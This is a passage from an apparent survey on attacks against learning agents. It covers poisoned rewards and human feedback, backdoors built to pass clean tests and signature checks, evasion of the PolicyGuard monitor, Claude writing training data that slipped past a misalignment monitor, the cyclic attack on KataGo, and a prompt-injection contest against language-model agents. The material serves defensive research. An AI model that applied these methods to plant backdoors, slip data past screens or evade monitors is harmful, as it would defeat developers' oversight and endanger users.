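Checks on the data might also catch the attack. A search for duplicates would probably find 49 identical episodes, but it wouldn't help against a single invented episode. Ozisik and Thomas argue that a developer who doesn't know the task's transition law can't reliably tell an invented episode from a rare real one, and that discarding rare events would itself be dangerous. Medical knowledge may rule out some invented episodes, but someone would have to work out which ones for each task.

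The same concern applies to the safety test for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, because someone might insert false prompts among the sampled ones.

### Poisoned rewards and human feedback

Poisoned training data are less dangerous if the test data are clean and the damage shows up in ordinary episodes. This is usually the case for attacks on rewards. *COPA* (2022) reviews early work in which the attacker changes rewards in a stored dataset or during live training, either to make the agent learn a policy the attacker has chosen or to reduce its reward on the original task.

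If a robot succeeds in 800 of 1,000 deliveries by one route and 600 of 1,000 by another, an attacker can make the second route look better by relabeling 201 of the first route's successes as failures, about 10 percent of all the records. The robot then learns to take the worse route, but a test on clean data will still show that it succeeds only 60 percent of the time.

Attackers can also corrupt human feedback. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) attacked an agent that learns through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For each new piece of behaviour, the agent asks people for m comparisons with a fixed reference and infers a reward from the average answer. The attacker intercepts the answers and leaves them unchanged when the behaviour fits the policy it wants the agent to learn. Otherwise, it replaces them with answers that imply a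 reward of zero.

Yang and colleagues prove that the agent then learns a policy close to the attacker's target policy. They tested this on an 11-by-11 grid where moving right had the highest average reward, 0.8, and moving down had the lowest, 0.2. Under attack, the agent learned to move down. The attacker had to intervene less often over time, because an agent that prefers the target policy seldom tries anything else.

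The defence assumes that the attacker can change at most C of the m answers about any one piece of behaviour. It raises every average answer a little, and low averages more, so that the agent keeps exploring options whose answers the attacker may have lowered. Over 25 million trials, the defended agent chose the best action 97.72 percent of the time under attack, the same rate as an undefended agent that was not attacked.

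That result is weak evidence about realistic attackers, because its attacker changes only about one answer in 1.6 million. With the paper's settings, its formulas give about 8 trillion comparisons for each piece of behaviour, and the attacker changes the answers to about 5 million of them. Yang and colleagues also note that no algorithm can work if the attacker can change an unlimited number of answers.

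When an agent learns from stored feedback, an error of order √ε, where ε is the corrupted fraction of the data, can be multiplied by large factors. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) bounds the loss at order √ε·H²·d^(3/2) for episodes of H steps and d features, apart from one further factor. If 1 percent of the data is corrupt, H is 5 and d is 4, this comes to 20. An agent that can earn at most 1 per step can't lose more than 5 per episode, so the guarantee is uninformative until ε falls well below 1 percent.

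### Why a clean test misses a backdoor

A clean test misses a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in ordinary episodes. Even if the trigger appeared by chance in one test episode in a million, a tester who ran 3,000 episodes would have a 99.7 percent chance of never seeing it, whereas the attacker decides how often it appears once the agent is in use.

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) showed that an attack can be both secret and reliable. Earlier attacks gave the agent a fixed bonus for taking the attacker's chosen action when the trigger was present, and a fixed penalty for any other action. Rathbun and colleagues constructed two small tasks where this method fails. In one, it doesn't teach the agent the chosen action, however large the bonus. In the other, it makes the agent worse at its normal job, because the agent learns to take a slower route that offers more chances to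 collect the bonus.

Their own attack adjusts the false rewards to the future reward the agent can currently expect, so that triggered states don't affect the value of actions in other states. They prove that a policy for the altered task is optimal in triggered states only if it always takes the attacker's action there, and optimal in all other states exactly when it would have been optimal without the attack. An agent that learns an optimal policy therefore learns the backdoor and does just as well on a clean test as an agent trained without the attack.

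The proof assumes that triggered states never occur in the normal task, and under that condition testing without the trigger cannot reveal the attack. The attacker must have broken into the machine on which the agent trains. In experiments on six tasks, including robot navigation, driving and share trading, Rathbun and colleagues reported that their attack worked better than earlier ones while altering less than 0.05 percent of the training data.

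A tester who searches for the trigger may do no better. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their trigger is a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier behaves exactly like the original unless the input carries a valid signature, so a tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two differ.

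The theorem assumes that secure signature schemes exist, that the tester has limited computing power, and that the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone who could read the program might notice the part that checks signatures. A second construction is undetectable even to a tester who has the full network and its training data, but it works only for certain simple networks with random features and needs stronger assumptions. In both cases the attacker does the training, as when a company pays an outside supplier for a finished model.

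### Catching a backdoor in the act

These results concern tests before deployment. Once the attacker uses the trigger, a monitor may detect that the agent is doing something it wouldn't normally do. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) presents a monitor that needs no access to the agent's internal workings. It first fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the pattern of the agent's states and actions over 20,000 episodes in an environment known to be clean. In use, it scores each step by the model's uncertainty about it, so steps unlike anything in the clean episodes get high scores.

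The model can score only complete episodes, but a monitor has to work before the episode ends. PolicyGuard therefore joins the steps so far to the endings of many recorded episodes and averages the middle half of the resulting scores.

On seven games, PolicyGuard gave a randomly chosen triggered step a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one about 86 percent of the time, whether the trigger was in the image or consisted of an opponent's moves. Guo and Huang also tested backdoors that use a separate program to take over when the trigger appears. Several older defences did no better than chance against these backdoors, while PolicyGuard did slightly better than it had against the earlier ones.

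In practice, the false alarm rate matters more. Against a recent attack on two Atari games, PolicyGuard caught 75 to 80 percent of triggered steps but also flagged about 10 percent of normal ones, or about 20 false alarms in a 200-step episode. If one step in 1,000 were triggered, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. An operator could use such alarms to decide which episodes to examine, but couldn't stop the agent at every alarm.

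Guo and Huang also tested an attacker who knows about the monitor and chooses backdoor actions that it scores as normal. In two games, this backdoor worked only when the attacker poisoned more than 40 percent of the training data. Above that level, the agent also played noticeably worse without the trigger, and the monitor's scores rose again. This is encouraging, though it covers only one strategy for evading the monitor.

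PolicyGuard still assumes that normal use resembles the clean episodes. Its accuracy fell sharply when Guo and Huang added enough random noise to the states. A new floor in the warehouse could also set off alarms, even with no attacker.

### Training data that passes inspection

Developers of language models also screen training data before using it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) tested this defence at Anthropic by having the company's model, Claude, act as the attacker. Claude had to write training data that would get past a monitor similar to those the company uses and make a small research model misaligned. It could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

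The screen faced an adaptive attacker with unlimited tries and no penalty for failing, and a low error rate protects least against such an attacker. Balcells Obeso and colleagues describe the game as deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is one of several defences. The result shows that harmful data can pass this kind of screen, but it doesn't establish whether an outsider without access to the screen would find such data, or whether the data would have the same effect on a large model.

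The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs depends on the attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. It also cites a study in which poisoning less than about 5 percent of the human preference data failed to produce a backdoor that worked on every request.

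Clarke and colleagues then found that adding clean data can strengthen a data poisoning attack. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained only on these poisoned lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the newly trained copy answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists led to German answers at most 4 percent of the time.

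The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. Under that instruction, 6.7 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3 percent before training. When they replaced four-fifths of the examples with honest answers given under a normal instruction, the figure rose to 15.7 percent under the passing-grade instruction but stayed at about 4 percent under the normal one. In a small image classifier, adding correctly labelled digits raised the success rate of a backdoor from 9.8 to 60.5 percent.

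They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so training can't separate their effects and mostly attributes the trait to the task. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, show that the task isn't responsible. The share of the trait that the trigger then calls up is

1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) ),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how alike the two kinds are. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists changing the response to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, the share is 3 percent without clean data and 76 percent with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The formula doesn't explain every result. One of the two language models also learned the German habit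 from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data.

Screening each dataset separately assumes that its effect doesn't depend on the rest of the training data, and these experiments contradict that. They also show that the poisoned share of the data can be a poor measure of the danger, since the same 5,000 lists had no effect when they were all of the training data but a large effect when they were 5 percent of it. Clarke and colleagues built the poisoned data themselves and, apart from the image classifier, used only two small language models, so nobody knows yet how often this happens by accident or in large training runs. Developers can test the model trained on the full mixture, but they will find the backdoor only if the test includes the trigger or something close to it.

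## Experiments with adversarial opponents and altered observations

An attacker who can't change an agent's training data can still study the trained agent and search for situations where it fails. Researchers have run such searches against agents that play video games, play Go, drive cars and control robots.

Huang and colleagues (2017) sharply reduced the scores of game-playing agents by making small changes to the agents' video input, designed to mislead their neural networks. This attack requires access to the agent's inputs. Gleave and colleagues (2020) removed that requirement by training an adversarial policy, an opponent that acts in the same simulated world as its victim and learns to make that one agent fail. The victims were simulated humanoids that had learned by playing against each other, and the adversaries beat them by behaving oddly rather than by playing well. But the victims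 performed worse than people would, so a much stronger agent might not have this weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) by attacking a program that plays Go far better than any human.

### Training an opponent for one program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

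KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Its neural network takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to search through ways the game might continue. Visits measure the amount of search and are roughly the number of positions KataGo examines. More visits make it stronger. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits for a network from late 2023.

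KataGo learns by self-play: it plays many games against itself, and its network learns to imitate the moves that the search chose and to predict who won. Idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium policy, which has the minimax guarantee against every opponent. KataGo's training has not been proved to converge in this way, but a program that has practised against an ever stronger opponent might still seem hard to exploit.

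Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a second network, the adversary, in games against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which requires running the network on any position but not reading its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the full program and learn little, so training started against an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the adversary won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one with more search.

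The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass, which ends the game, when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took about 20 days of computing on one V100 graphics chip, or 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program.

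### The cyclic attack

The new adversary places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it. Once KataGo's stones form a ring around the group, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points next to it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring, which decides the game.

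With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against it at this setting, and 95.7 percent of 1,052 games against the patched version. With 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary used 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

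The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Results against one kind of opponent are therefore weak evidence of results against another. ELF OpenGo, another Go program, once won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the top 30. If those games were i.i.d., they support an upper bound of about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence, on how often it loses to such players. People have since beaten ELF OpenGo with the cyclic attack. Those games come from a different distribution, so the bound doesn't apply to them and may well be correct.

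The adversary transferred weakly to other Go programs. Without further training, it won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, even though its search kept predicting KataGo's replies instead of theirs. A human could adapt much better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without computer help, winning more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a head start that would almost guarantee a win for a human professional.

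Ordinary play is still not enough to beat these programs on equal terms. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start in each game, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had said beforehand that humans cannot beat AI in an even game, according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. By contrast, a weaker player who knew the attack could give an older version of KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win.

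In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat top Go programs by playing badly on purpose, even after giving the programs nine handicap stones, according to 凤凰网's news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark was not a test of current networks, but it suggests that strong players think the weakness is still there.

### Training on the attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with the cyclic attack under way. Within five months, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

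Tseng and colleagues also attacked later versions of KataGo. Further training raised the attack's win rate from 0 to 92 percent, using 8 percent of the computing spent on the defence. The win rate was lower when KataGo searched more. One adversary won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developers added positions from that adversary's games to the training data, and its win rate fell to 3 percent against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which makes KataGo form a larger ring, and it won 75 percent of games against the May network at 4,096 visits.

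They also found a "gift attack" that doesn't use a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position stops it from recapturing. This saves a group of the adversary's stones that should have been lost. The attack won 91 percent of games against the December network at 512 visits. Adding positions from it to the training data reduced the attack's win rate to zero in 200 games against the May network.

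Each time, the defence worked against the attack the developers had seen. This is the expected result if training on examples mainly teaches the network about similar positions. A person who learns why the ring is in danger can apply the lesson to a ring of any size, and Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could defend against all the cyclic variants almost every time.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

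A defender that trains against many attacks in turn might eventually run out of new ones to learn. Tseng and colleagues tried this for nine rounds, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo. In each round, they trained the defender against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved defender. The defender played 18 percent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

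With 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95 percent of games against the adversary it was training on. The final defender also beat all the adversaries from the first eight rounds. A tester who drew opponents at random from those eight would therefore have seen a low failure rate and could have put a valid confidence bound on it.

Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary that had never played the earlier defenders. It won 81 percent of games against the final defender at 512 visits, with less than 5 percent of the defender's training compute. Another new adversary won 91 percent. Both used forms of the cyclic attack. After its ninth round of training, the original adversary still won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536.

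Across the nine rounds, training adversaries to find new attacks took 5,114 chip-days, while training defenders to stop known attacks took 282. The defence also weakened ordinary play. The final defender lost 66 percent of its games to the undefended 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits.

### A different network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the cyclic attack probably all use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails when the group forms a large ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

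The new program reached roughly the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5 percent of games to the original adversary, which had never played it. After further training against the new program, the adversary won 78 percent of games even when the program used 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore isn't the sole cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same strengths and weaknesses gives a program little incentive to explore positions that both misjudge. They didn't test this explanation directly.

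Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates between the two designs. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the attack's success rate was 24 percent against this network and 70 percent against a purely convolutional one. Both networks had learned from human games instead of self-play. The alternating network better resisted a fixed set of attacks, but earlier defences had also passed that kind of test and then lost to an adversary trained against them.

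The table shows how well the main attacks worked as the victim searched more. The last column gives the compute used to train the adversary, including any used to train an earlier adversary it was built from, as a percentage of the victim's training compute. Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute than Wang and colleagues did, so the table lists the original attack at 10 percent instead of 14.

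| Victim | Adversary | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Share of victim's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | | 97% | | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | | | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Final defender after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | | 59% | 42% | 26% |
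| Final defender after nine rounds | New adversary | 81% | 4% | | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | | | 78% | 467% |

The attack on the vision transformer appears to require a lot of compute because the victim had little training and the adversary started with a lot of earlier training. The adversary's additional training took about 410 chip-days, compared with 563 for the victim's training.

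### How much search and limited access help

More search weakens all of these attacks and nearly stops some. The new adversary that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won 4 percent at 4,096. An operator who can tolerate the delay can therefore use more search to make attacks harder, but can't tell in advance whether it will stop the next adversary.

The attacker also needs to query the victim's network many times. For each of its moves, the adversary examines about 600 positions and runs the victim's network on roughly half of them. That adds up to about 37,500 queries in a 250-move game, in which the adversary makes 125 moves, and training takes many games. A company that runs its agent on its own servers could limit or notice so many queries, but this won't protect the agent once attackers can download it or another agent with the same weakness.

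People can then carry out some of the attacks by hand, with no queries beyond the game itself. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes Pelrine's attempts against the December 2023 network. He needed more than 20 tries to win with one cyclic attack at 512 visits. The attack with the larger ring worked on his third try, at 4,096 visits. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo used a single visit, and failed at 256 and 512. An attack's win rate when a program plays it is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is when a person does.

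In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, one of KataGo's developers argued against reading much into the particular variant an adversary finds, since most are still cyclic attacks. On this view, KataGo has one deep weakness rather than many separate ones. A general repair could therefore address most of the variants, but none of the three defences provided one.

### Do safety constraints survive altered observations?

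KataGo only has to play a board game well, but developers of safety-critical agents often add an explicit constraint, such as a limit on how often a robot may leave a permitted area. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Zuxin Liu and colleagues tested whether agents still satisfy such constraints when an attacker alters their observations.

The experiments used simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots called ants. In the "run" task, an agent earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries, and incurs a cost if it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. In the "circle" task, it earns reward for running around a circle, but must stay inside a zone narrower than the circle. Training maximises the reward while keeping the expected cost below a threshold.

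An agent trained this way is vulnerable even if training succeeds perfectly. The policy that earns the most reward within the cost limit reaches that limit, because it could trade any unused cost for more reward. A small disturbance can therefore make it exceed the limit. By definition, any policy that earns more reward than the best safe policy is unsafe, so an attacker who alters the observations to make the agent earn more than this will always make it break the constraint.

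The attacker could change each number in the observation by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant. Liu and colleagues compared three attacks. One maximises the cost, another maximises the reward, and the third, an improved version of an older attack, changes the agent's actions as much as possible, but only when the agent is close to danger. The table gives the average cost per episode under the most damaging of the three. The defended agents trained under the reward-maximising attack.

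| Task | Cost without attack | Cost under attack | Cost under attack, defended agent | Reward lost by defending, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 0.2 | 184 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Drone, run | 0 | 79 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ant, run | 1.3 | 121 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car, circle | 1.3 | 89 | 2.2 | 39% |
| Drone, circle | 4.6 | 29 | 6.8 | 49% |
| Ant, circle | 4.5 | 81 | 5.7 | 34% |

In the car's run task, the reward-maximising attack raised the reward from 561 to 625 while the car broke its constraint far more often. In the drone's circle task, the same attack would be easier to detect from the reward, which fell from 707 to 122.

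The choice of attack also matters for testing. The original version of the older attack, designed to reduce an agent's reward, often caused few violations, apparently because a robot that performs badly also stays away from danger. In the car's circle task, it reduced safety less than random noise did, so a developer who tested only with that attack would have overestimated the car's safety.

Training under attack greatly reduced the cost in every task. A defence from earlier work on state-adversarial MDPs, which penalises the policy for acting differently when an observation changes slightly, did much worse. In the car's circle task, its cost under attack was still 126. But Liu and colleagues tested their defended agents with alterations of the same size as in training, and mostly with the same kinds of attack. An agent that is safe against the worst attack of a given size is safe against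 every attack of that size, but these experiments only approximated the worst attack. The Go experiments show how much more damage a newly trained attacker can do.

### Why robust agents perform worse

The defended robots gave up between 11 and 49 percent of their normal reward. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) examined whether such losses can be avoided. In theory they can, if the attacker can alter observations only in ways that leave the best action unchanged. Some policy is then optimal both with and without the attack, because a robot that always takes the best action for the observation it receives will still take the right action.

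In practice, training doesn't find that policy. Li and colleagues trained four simulated robots in the standard way and then against the strongest attacker they could construct at each step. They tested each robot with six attacks, two of which train an attacker against the agent being tested. The table gives the average reward without an attack, followed by the reward under the worst of the six.

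| Robot | Standard training | Training against the strongest attacker | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attacker improved the worst case for every robot, but reduced the normal reward by between 32 and 72 percent. Li and colleagues attribute this loss to the training algorithm, which improves the policy in small steps and stops when no small step helps. A strong attacker heavily penalises the fragile policies that lie between a mediocre robust policy and a good one, so the algorithm gets stuck at the mediocre one. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, this happened from about a third of the starting policies.

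BARPO mixes some standard training with training against a milder attacker, which looks for the alteration that most changes the agent's choice of action instead of the one that does the most harm. This recovered most or all of the normal reward and gave better worst-case results than training against the strongest attacker did. The trade-off between normal and worst-case reward is therefore partly a failure of training methods, and developers can hope to reduce it further. But the robots trained with BARPO still lost between 34 and 64 percent of their reward under the worst attack. These figures measure only reward, so they don't show whether a robot would have kept to a safety constraint.

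A contest from October 2026 suggests that altered observations can produce the same cycle of attack and defence as in Go. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI agents took turns revising programs that attack and defend a humanoid robot's sensor readings and motor commands. The defender added checks on message order and on the robot's position and orientation. One later attack reported false progress at a rate just below the defender's speed limit, and another kept false rotation readings just below the alarm threshold.

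Without a defence, the robot failed in 30 of 40 attacked episodes. When the researchers tested defences against those successful attacks in 90 further episodes, the robot reached its goal in only 11. With defences, it also failed in 16 of 30 episodes in which the attack alone had been harmless. The defences did no harm without an attack, so they may have reacted badly to false readings that the robot would otherwise have tolerated.

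### Attacks by bystanders

The attackers described so far either played against the agent or altered its inputs. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker control only of bystanders, which have no part in the agent's task. The bystanders were units that belonged to neither side in the strategy game StarCraft II, and other cars in a driving simulator.

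Peng and colleagues trained the bystanders to harm or delay the victims. The bystanders couldn't see the victims' rewards or the whole scene, so a second network learned to estimate, from what the bystanders could see, how much each step contributed to the victims' eventual failure. The attacker only needed to know how the victims had fared at the end of each episode.

On four StarCraft maps, the victims' success rate fell from 95–100 percent to 0–10 percent. It fell from 100 to 12 percent on a simulated highway with three victim cars and three hostile ones, and from 72 to 28 percent at an intersection where three hostile cars faced a single victim. Peng and colleagues report that existing defences failed to stop the attack in a few experiments.

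These results widen the range of attackers that a safety case must cover, because anyone can be a bystander on a public road. But they don't show how much of the failure came from weaknesses in the victim agents. Three cooperating cars can probably block an intersection no matter who drives the fourth. A researcher would need to know how well the best possible driver would do against the same three cars to tell whether the agent was weak or the task was impossible.

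### What a frozen victim can show

Go makes that comparison possible. If the players alternate colours, a perfect player would win at least half of its games against any opponent. Exploitability is the difference between this and what the agent achieves against its worst-case opponent. Nobody can compute the worst-case opponent in a game as large as Go, but it must do at least as well as any adversary that researchers have found. So if w is an adversary's true win rate,

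exploitability ≥ w − 1/2.

The i.i.d. assumption is reasonable here because both players are frozen and each game is a fresh draw, so the same statistics that could not certify KataGo as safe can show that it is exploitable. The adversary won 95.7 percent of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, so the true win rate is at least about 92 percent, provided that the researchers chose the adversary before playing these games. KataGo's exploitability at that setting is therefore at least about 42 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

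The inequality holds in only one direction, so a failed attack does not show that an agent is safe. In the nine rounds of training, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the defenders they were trained to beat. Those defenders looked robust until the ninth-round adversary beat them all. Training can also stall and then suddenly succeed. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred chip-days before it learned a strategy that worked against a version of KataGo that used a lot of search.

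A lower bound on exploitability also doesn't measure how often attacks will happen in use. That depends on who wants the agent to fail, what access they have and whether the developer changes the agent in the meantime. KataGo came out in 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals played against it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their attack was published. Afterwards, people used the attack to beat several of the strongest Go programs, including some that the researchers had never attacked.

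## Evidence from public contests and deployed agents

People played KataGo for years without finding the weakness that a trained adversary later exposed. Some developers hold public contests to find such weaknesses. A contest in which thousands of people choose their own cases is closer to a real attack than testing on sampled cases, although the contestants are volunteers and must follow the contest's rules.

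### OpenAI Five against the internet

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five each defend a base and try to destroy the other's. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent, OpenAI Five, mostly through games against itself. In April 2019 the agent beat the reigning world champions, and OpenAI then let anyone play against it online for four days. OpenAI (2019) said it wanted to learn how far people could exploit the agent or reliably beat it.

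*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that its agent won 99.4 percent of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. Only 29 teams beat the agent, winning 42 games between them. The agent's wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, usually because it was losing. Without those games, the win rate is 99.0 percent.

OpenAI's Dota 2 agent won 7,215 public games against humans and lost 42. If those games had been i.i.d., Hoeffding's inequality would limit the agent's loss rate against such opponents to about 2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team accounted for 10 of the 42 losses. ONE Esports reports that the team won those ten games in a row, each time by split-pushing, a strategy in which players spread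 out and attack in several places. Berner and colleagues describe the agent as relying heavily on large group battles, so split-pushing may have denied it the kind of fighting it was best at.

If games were independent and the agent had a 0.6 percent chance of losing each one, the chance of ten losses in a row anywhere in the contest would be less than one in 10¹⁸. The team that won ten straight games was clearly much more dangerous than the average opponent. If the team had been chosen beforehand, its streak would put its true win rate above 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Because it was singled out only afterward, a union bound over every game at which such a streak could have begun lowers that figure to 30 percent. This is still about 50 times the agent's average loss rate, which the team barely affected because its ten games were only 0.14 percent of the total.

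An opponent must win more than half its games to establish that an agent is exploitable, so a 30 percent win rate isn't enough. OpenAI soon trained such an opponent, Rerun, from scratch with about a fifth of the computing used for OpenAI Five, and it won more than 98 percent of its games against OpenAI Five. If the game is roughly even between the two sides, OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 48 percentage points out of 50. Rerun was probably just a better player and wasn't trained to find OpenAI Five's weaknesses, but the public matches gave little indication that OpenAI Five could lose so often.

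OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, was more hopeful. In GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, he says that nobody found the easy exploits that affect hand-programmed bots, and that this gives more confidence that future systems can be made robust. The first point is fair, since people needed 459 games to win once, and even the teams that won at least one game won only 24 percent of theirs. The second point is weaker because the contest ended after four days, leaving other teams little time to copy the strategy that had won ten times.

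### 1.8 million attacks on language-model agents

Language-model agents, trained partly by reinforcement learning, now read email, browse the web and run programs. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text that makes such an agent break its rules or follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into the conversation, and indirect if the agent comes across it while working, for example on a web page.

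In March and April 2025, the testing company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest, sponsored by UK AISI and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built from 22 leading models about 1.8 million times, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Each of the 44 scenarios gave the agent simulated tools and explicit rules. In one, an agent acting as a medical clerk had access to 100 patients' records but was not allowed to reveal other patients' records to the current user. The attacks succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed in every type of scenario.

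The failure rate depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per session. About 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded, but a session could include many attempts, and 12.7 percent of sessions ended in a violation. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions and direct injections in 5.7 percent.

These rates don't estimate a fixed property of the models, because the attempts were far from i.i.d. Entrants saw each result immediately and revised their next attempt. OpenAI's o3 was added late, which may have inflated its failure rate. Some prizes rewarded the number of successes, which gave entrants a reason to reuse whatever worked, so the number of separate weaknesses is smaller than the 62,000 successes.

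The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. A single attack per scenario produced violations in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten, most models failed in nearly all scenarios. These rates apply to an attacker who starts with attacks that have already worked on some model.

Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One template, with only the requested task changed, worked in 45 to 58 percent of scenarios on three of Google's Gemini models and in 33 percent on two models from other companies. Using one model to check another therefore adds less protection than it seems to, because the same attack may work on both.

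Attacks that work on one model don't always work on others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later contest with 13 models and 41 scenarios, which produced more than 8,000 successful indirect injections. The organisers published 95 attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model, that hadn't worked on any of the closed models. They chose those attacks because they hadn't transferred, so the number doesn't show how often attacks fail to transfer.

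### Twelve defences that had looked strong

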